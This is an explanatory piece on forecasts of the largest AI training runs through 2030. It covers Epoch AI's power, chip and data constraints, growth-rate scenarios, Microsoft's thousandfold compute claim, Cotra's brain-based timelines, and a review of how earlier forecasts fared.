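Extending this pattern gives a penalty of about 1.8 times for 23 sites, and Epoch AI estimates a penalty of six times for 10,000 sites. Companies that can afford dedicated fibre would therefore do better to synchronize after every update, as in the 10-gigawatt example. DiLoCo is more useful to groups that rely on ordinary internet connections.

The largest pre-training runs conducted over the internet used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at most about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. One of them trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The sites in that run trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

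Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute, because most of the work is generating answers, and the computers that do this can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to generate answers when it trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model.

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth would allow much larger training runs over the internet, and finding enough computers is the harder problem. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. A training run at that rate for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

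## Forecasts of frontier training runs to 2030

No known training run has come near the data-movement limits, so over the next few years the size of the largest runs will depend mainly on how many chips developers can buy and power. Most forecasters extrapolate the growth of training compute and check whether physical supplies would allow it. Others start from a capability, estimate how much compute a model would need to have it, and estimate when a developer could afford that much.

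### Epoch AI's forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI extrapolated the growth it had measured in training compute, about fourfold a year, and estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

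| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to the peak speed of one H100, so a faster chip counts as several.

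Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Llama 3 405B, whose 16,000 GPUs each needed about 1,700 watts, including a share of the networking and cooling, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. By 2030, Epoch AI assumed, chips would do four times as much arithmetic per watt, 8-bit numbers would double that, and runs would last three times as long:

$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6\ \text{GW}$$

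To estimate supply, it assumed that US data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW. Other computing would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have about 8 GW, only slightly more than the 6 GW it needs.

Chip supply looked less restrictive. Its bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Epoch AI's central estimate was that a single run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

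The range for data is close to what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies. With 400 trillion tokens, a developer could train a dense model with 20 trillion parameters, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But recent MoE models use much more text for their size. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 625 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio 400 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of only about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer short of text could generate more with other models, or train a model with more active parameters, which would cost more to serve.

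Epoch AI forecast what is feasible and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a run requires.

### Updates from 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, similarly projected that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest of 2025 if compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. With Grok 4 as the 2025 baseline, that is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A cluster for such a training run would cost about $200 billion, which Epoch AI thought AI companies could justify if their revenue kept tripling every year. It listed a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. It also said that automating AI research could make compute grow faster.

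The trend cannot continue for long after 2030 because the largest training run is growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips. According to that report, a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed chips while it was running, and Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow by a factor of 2.3 each year. Over five years, capacity would grow 64-fold and the largest run 1,000-fold, so the run's share would rise to 39%. Doubling the length of the run would halve that share.

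Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) sets out three scenarios for the largest training cluster of 2030, which differ mainly in how much is invested. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but AI progress disappoints and investment levels off at $30 billion. In the median scenario, compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation soon and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. Epoch AI first assumed more investment in the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered it after adding up the power that all the projected runs would need.

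Epoch AI also worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, on the power demand of the largest run. Their forecast divides the growth of compute by the growth of energy efficiency and of run length. Compute was growing four to five times a year, and the leading GPUs were becoming 40% more efficient each year. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year. With the middle values, power demand would grow by a factor of

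$$\frac{4.5}{1.4 \times 1.15} \approx 2.8$$

a year. In the past it had grown 2.2 times a year. From a range of 2.2 to 2.9, Epoch AI and EPRI concluded that the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They did not model whether utilities could supply that much, and they were least sure about the upper end. They also found it plausible that the total capacity of AI data centres would pass 100 GW worldwide and 50 GW in the United States by 2030.

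*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share would rise to 15–20%, so its compute would grow faster than the total. By 2027, that company would use most of its compute for post-training and experiments, which would leave a smaller share for pre-training.

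### Microsoft's thousandfold claim

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, makes the boldest recent prediction. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026), he expects "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028, less than three years after he wrote. In a keynote two months later, Microsoft AI promises three more orders of magnitude of compute for frontier models "in the next few years" (transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). Both claims come from a company that sells computing power, and neither text gives a calculation.

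Whether the claim is plausible depends on what "effective compute" means. Researchers often use the term for training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. At fivefold annual growth, training compute alone would rise about 80 times by the end of 2028. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would rise about 1,600 times, and a thousandfold increase would be slightly below trend. But Suleyman's essay also defines effective compute as the number of calculations a computer can run in a training job, which doesn't include better algorithms. By that definition, a thousandfold increase is more than ten times the trend.

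Suleyman also considers it plausible that companies will be adding 200 GW of AI computing a year by 2030. Each year's addition would be twice the 100 GW total that Epoch AI and EPRI described.

### A ceiling on the length of runs

Part of the past growth in compute came from longer runs, and that source has a natural limit. A developer who starts a run early has more time to train but has to use older chips and methods. Suppose that the developer wants a finished model by a fixed date and starts $L$ years before it, and that hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $r$. The effective compute of the run is then proportional to

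$$L\,e^{-rL}$$

which is largest when $L = 1/r$. Epoch AI put the yearly improvement at 3 times for algorithms and 1.35 times for the computing power that a dollar buys. This gives $r = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.4$, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If training times continued to grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would reach the ceiling in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer but all other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

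Developers have little reason to extend a run all the way to the ceiling, because a six-month run achieves 94% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run and finishes 2.6 months sooner after work begins. The recent runs with published durations lasted between 21 and 78 days, though none of them was the largest of its time. Longer runs may therefore have already stopped adding to the growth in training compute. Developers can compensate with more chips, and Epoch AI thinks they could add newly delivered chips in the middle of a run.

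### Longer lead times

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow because bigger projects take longer to build. Investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since they don't know what it will earn. They pay for a smaller step and wait for the resulting products to show a return before deciding on the next one, so longer build times slow overall growth.

| What a developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
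|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with the longer lead times it would take until around 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would cause a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI gets five years because it lets the delays accumulate from one step to the next, so the 2035 date depends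 heavily on that choice. Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase.

The argument applies to a company's whole stock of chips. Even if that stock grows more slowly, the company can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a year or two by giving that run a larger share of the chips.

Later construction has been faster than the table indicates. xAI had already built the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) reported in November 2025 that companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. The lead-time essay used Meta's Hyperion as an example of a project that takes four to five years, with an expected date of late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's 2026 projections have it running with 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

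### Competition for chips

A chip cannot train a model while it is answering users' questions. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference (running finished models) each took about a third of AI's power. Demand for inference has since risen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. xAI, which trained Grok 4 in the largest known training run, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

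Developers could also use more of their chips for final training runs. These runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Raising that share to 40% would allow a run four times as large on the same chips, which equals one year of growth at the rate Epoch AI assumed in 2024. But it would leave much less compute for the experiments that improve algorithms, and a company can make such a shift only once.

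The same limit applies to the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates, with less certainty than usual for its data, that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies start at 20% and their combined computing power keeps outgrowing the world's by that margin, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

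Production could speed up to match, but that would be extremely expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. For compute to keep growing fourfold a year, this spending would have to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun speeding up the whole economy. Otherwise, compute would grow more slowly but would not stop growing, since even constant spending adds new chips every year.

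### Measurements from late 2026

Epoch AI's most recent data show how fast the supply side is growing.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times |
| New chip capacity sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Power of the largest data centre | Since mid-2024 | 2.3 times |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
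| OpenAI's spending on compute | To late 2026 | 3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to late 2026 | 4 times |

The growth rate for new chips is the best guide to what the industry can sustain. Epoch AI reports that it fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth since 2022 measured the total stock of chips and included the surge of 2023.

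The leading supercomputers grew at the same 2.5-fold rate, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's summary of that study extrapolates to a machine needing 9 GW in 2030, in the middle of the range from Epoch AI and EPRI. Training compute grew faster than these machines because developers also trained for longer.

Since August 2024, the largest data centres have grown faster than chip supply. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Its projections for sites under construction rise more slowly, doubling about every ten months, from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. If the seven-month trend held, the record in January 2028 would be about 5 million. Companies may still announce or speed up other sites, but a site can take up to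 two years to build, so they have little time left.

These capacities are for whole data centres, and Epoch AI cautions that a developer does not necessarily devote all of one to a single run. If a developer did, and each H100-equivalent delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s (about 40% of its peak), the record site of May 2026 could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, five times the compute of Grok 4. At the 18% utilization of recent large MoE runs, the total would be a little over twice that of Grok 4.

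Spending shows no sign of the predicted slowdown. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. *AI data centers* also reports that five of the largest cloud and internet companies were on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in, so money could still run out there.

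### What different growth rates would mean

The gap between 2.5-fold and fivefold growth may look modest, but it compounds. Start with Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and let the largest run grow by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years its compute is

$$C(t) = 5 \times 10^{26} \times g^{\,t}$$

and the end of 2030 is 5.5 years away from the start. The table also estimates the hardware for the final run, assuming that it lasts nine months and that each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW each. With a 40% improvement every year, that falls to about 0.2 kW by the end of 2030.

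| Growth per year | Passes 10²⁸ FLOP | Passes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Compute at the end of 2030 | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | October 2028 | January 2032 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 8 million | 2 GW |
| 4 times until January 2028, then 2.5 times | September 2027 | October 2030 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 26 million | 5 GW |
| 4 times | September 2027 | November 2029 | 1 × 10³⁰ | 110 million | 22 GW |
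| 5 times | May 2027 | March 2029 | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 370 million | 77 GW |

Epoch AI's forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 is consistent with the fourfold path, which passes that level in November 2029. Another year of fourfold growth brings it to about 10³⁰, so two forecasts for 2030 can differ by a factor of four only because one is for January and the other is for December.

Sustained fivefold growth looks very unlikely because its final run would need 77 GW, about five times the top of the range from Epoch AI and EPRI. Even steady fourfold growth ends above that range. The mixed path fits the evidence best. It assumes that the leading companies keep growing faster than the industry for another year or so and can then grow only as fast as chip production. Companies already have plans to supply the power its final run would need.

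Even the early dates on the faster paths would be hard to meet. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents would need almost nine months to perform 10²⁸ FLOP at 40% utilization. To finish such a run in September 2027, a developer would have to start around the end of 2026 and use the world's largest data centre or several connected sites.

#### The value of better utilization

With the same chips and the same running time, doubling utilization doubles the compute of a run. On a path that grows by a factor $g$ each year, an improvement by a factor $u$ brings a given run forward by

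$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln u}{\ln g}$$

years. For $u = 2$ and $g = 4$, this is half a year. The first run of 10²⁸ FLOP would come in March 2027 instead of September. A 10% improvement, the size of gain that engineers have often reported from a single better routine, is worth 25 days.

Doubling utilization saves more time when hardware grows slowly, with a saving of nine months at 2.5-fold growth and five months at fivefold growth. It also reduces the power needed for the fourfold path's final run from 22 GW to 11 GW, which is within the range from Epoch AI and EPRI. But developers can double utilization only once or twice before they approach the chips' peak, whereas the difference between 2.5-fold and fivefold growth is a factor of 45 by the end of 2030.

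Errors in the starting point matter about as much as utilization does. If the true figure for Grok 4 is a third of the estimate, every date on the fourfold path falls nine and a half months later.

### From a capability to a date

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the second method in a 2020 draft report. She wanted to estimate when someone could train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used the human brain as a reference.

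Her main calculation has four steps:

1. The brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.
2. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so a transformative model might need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
3. Scaling laws of the time suggested that it would need about 10¹³ training examples.
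4. The cost of an example depends on how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. If that takes one second, training needs about 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. If it takes a thousand seconds, training needs a thousand times more.

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to versions of this calculation, with delays from one second to 32 years. The rest went to other reference points, including the computation a human brain does in a lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) and the computation all animal brains did over evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP), and to the possibility that none of these estimates is high enough.

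She then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years after that, up to about 1% of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 defensible.

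The fourfold path reaches 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, about the amount in her brain-based case that needs the least compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, a run in 2030 achieves as much as a run in 2020 with 16 times the compute, or 59,000 times if algorithms improve threefold a year. Replacing the slower rate with the faster one moves the result from the low end of her range for short delays into her range for delays of hours and days. But the measured gains come from language modelling and may not carry over to what a transformative model would have to learn.

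Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the reference points in 2021. He argued that brains and neural networks use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no evidence of how much the other needs. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median date earlier, to 2040. Her method is still useful for showing which assumptions most affect the date. But estimates of the compute required span 17 orders of magnitude, so a forecast of the largest training run in 2030 does little to settle when transformative AI will arrive.

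### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two of Cotra's three input forecasts were close to later data. A run the size of Grok 4 on H100s costs about $0.9 billion at 30% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, close to the $1 billion she expected for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year means the price halves every 2.3 years, also close to her forecast. Algorithms improved much faster than she assumed, with estimates for language models closer to a halving of the required compute every eight months.

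Simple extrapolation did badly over a longer period. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP for July 2025, which is about 170 times the estimated compute of Grok 4.

In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calculated that if the trend continued, by 2026 the largest training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. They concluded that growth had to slow within a few years. They were right that the old trend could not last, but they could not tell from this calculation how much growth would slow. It slowed to a rate that was still about fivefold a year, and the compute of the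 largest known run rose more than twentyfold from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

Epoch AI's forecast that training compute would grow fourfold a year has held up well so far. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. The low end of Epoch AI's forecast for power at a single site, 1 GW by 2030, was too cautious, since Epoch AI now lists a data centre of about 1.1 GW.

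*AI 2027* was close on the total supply of chips. Its growth rate implies about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then. Its forecast for single training runs was more aggressive. In late 2025, the scenario's fictional leading company is building data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. At 40% utilization, such a run would have taken 170 days on all the chips OpenAI had at the end of that year.

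Suleyman made a similar prediction in September 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection. He said that "we're going to be training models that are 1,000x larger" within three years, according to Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger" in three years* (2023). If he meant training compute and was comparing with GPT-4, he was forecasting about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026. The largest known run was 40 times smaller, and 100,000 GPUs running at the speed Microsoft achieved with MAI-Base-2 would take about 14 years to perform that much computation.

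He also said that Inflection itself would train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. Running all of the company's 22,000 H100s for the full 18 months at 40% utilization would have produced about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 20 times the compute used to train GPT-4.
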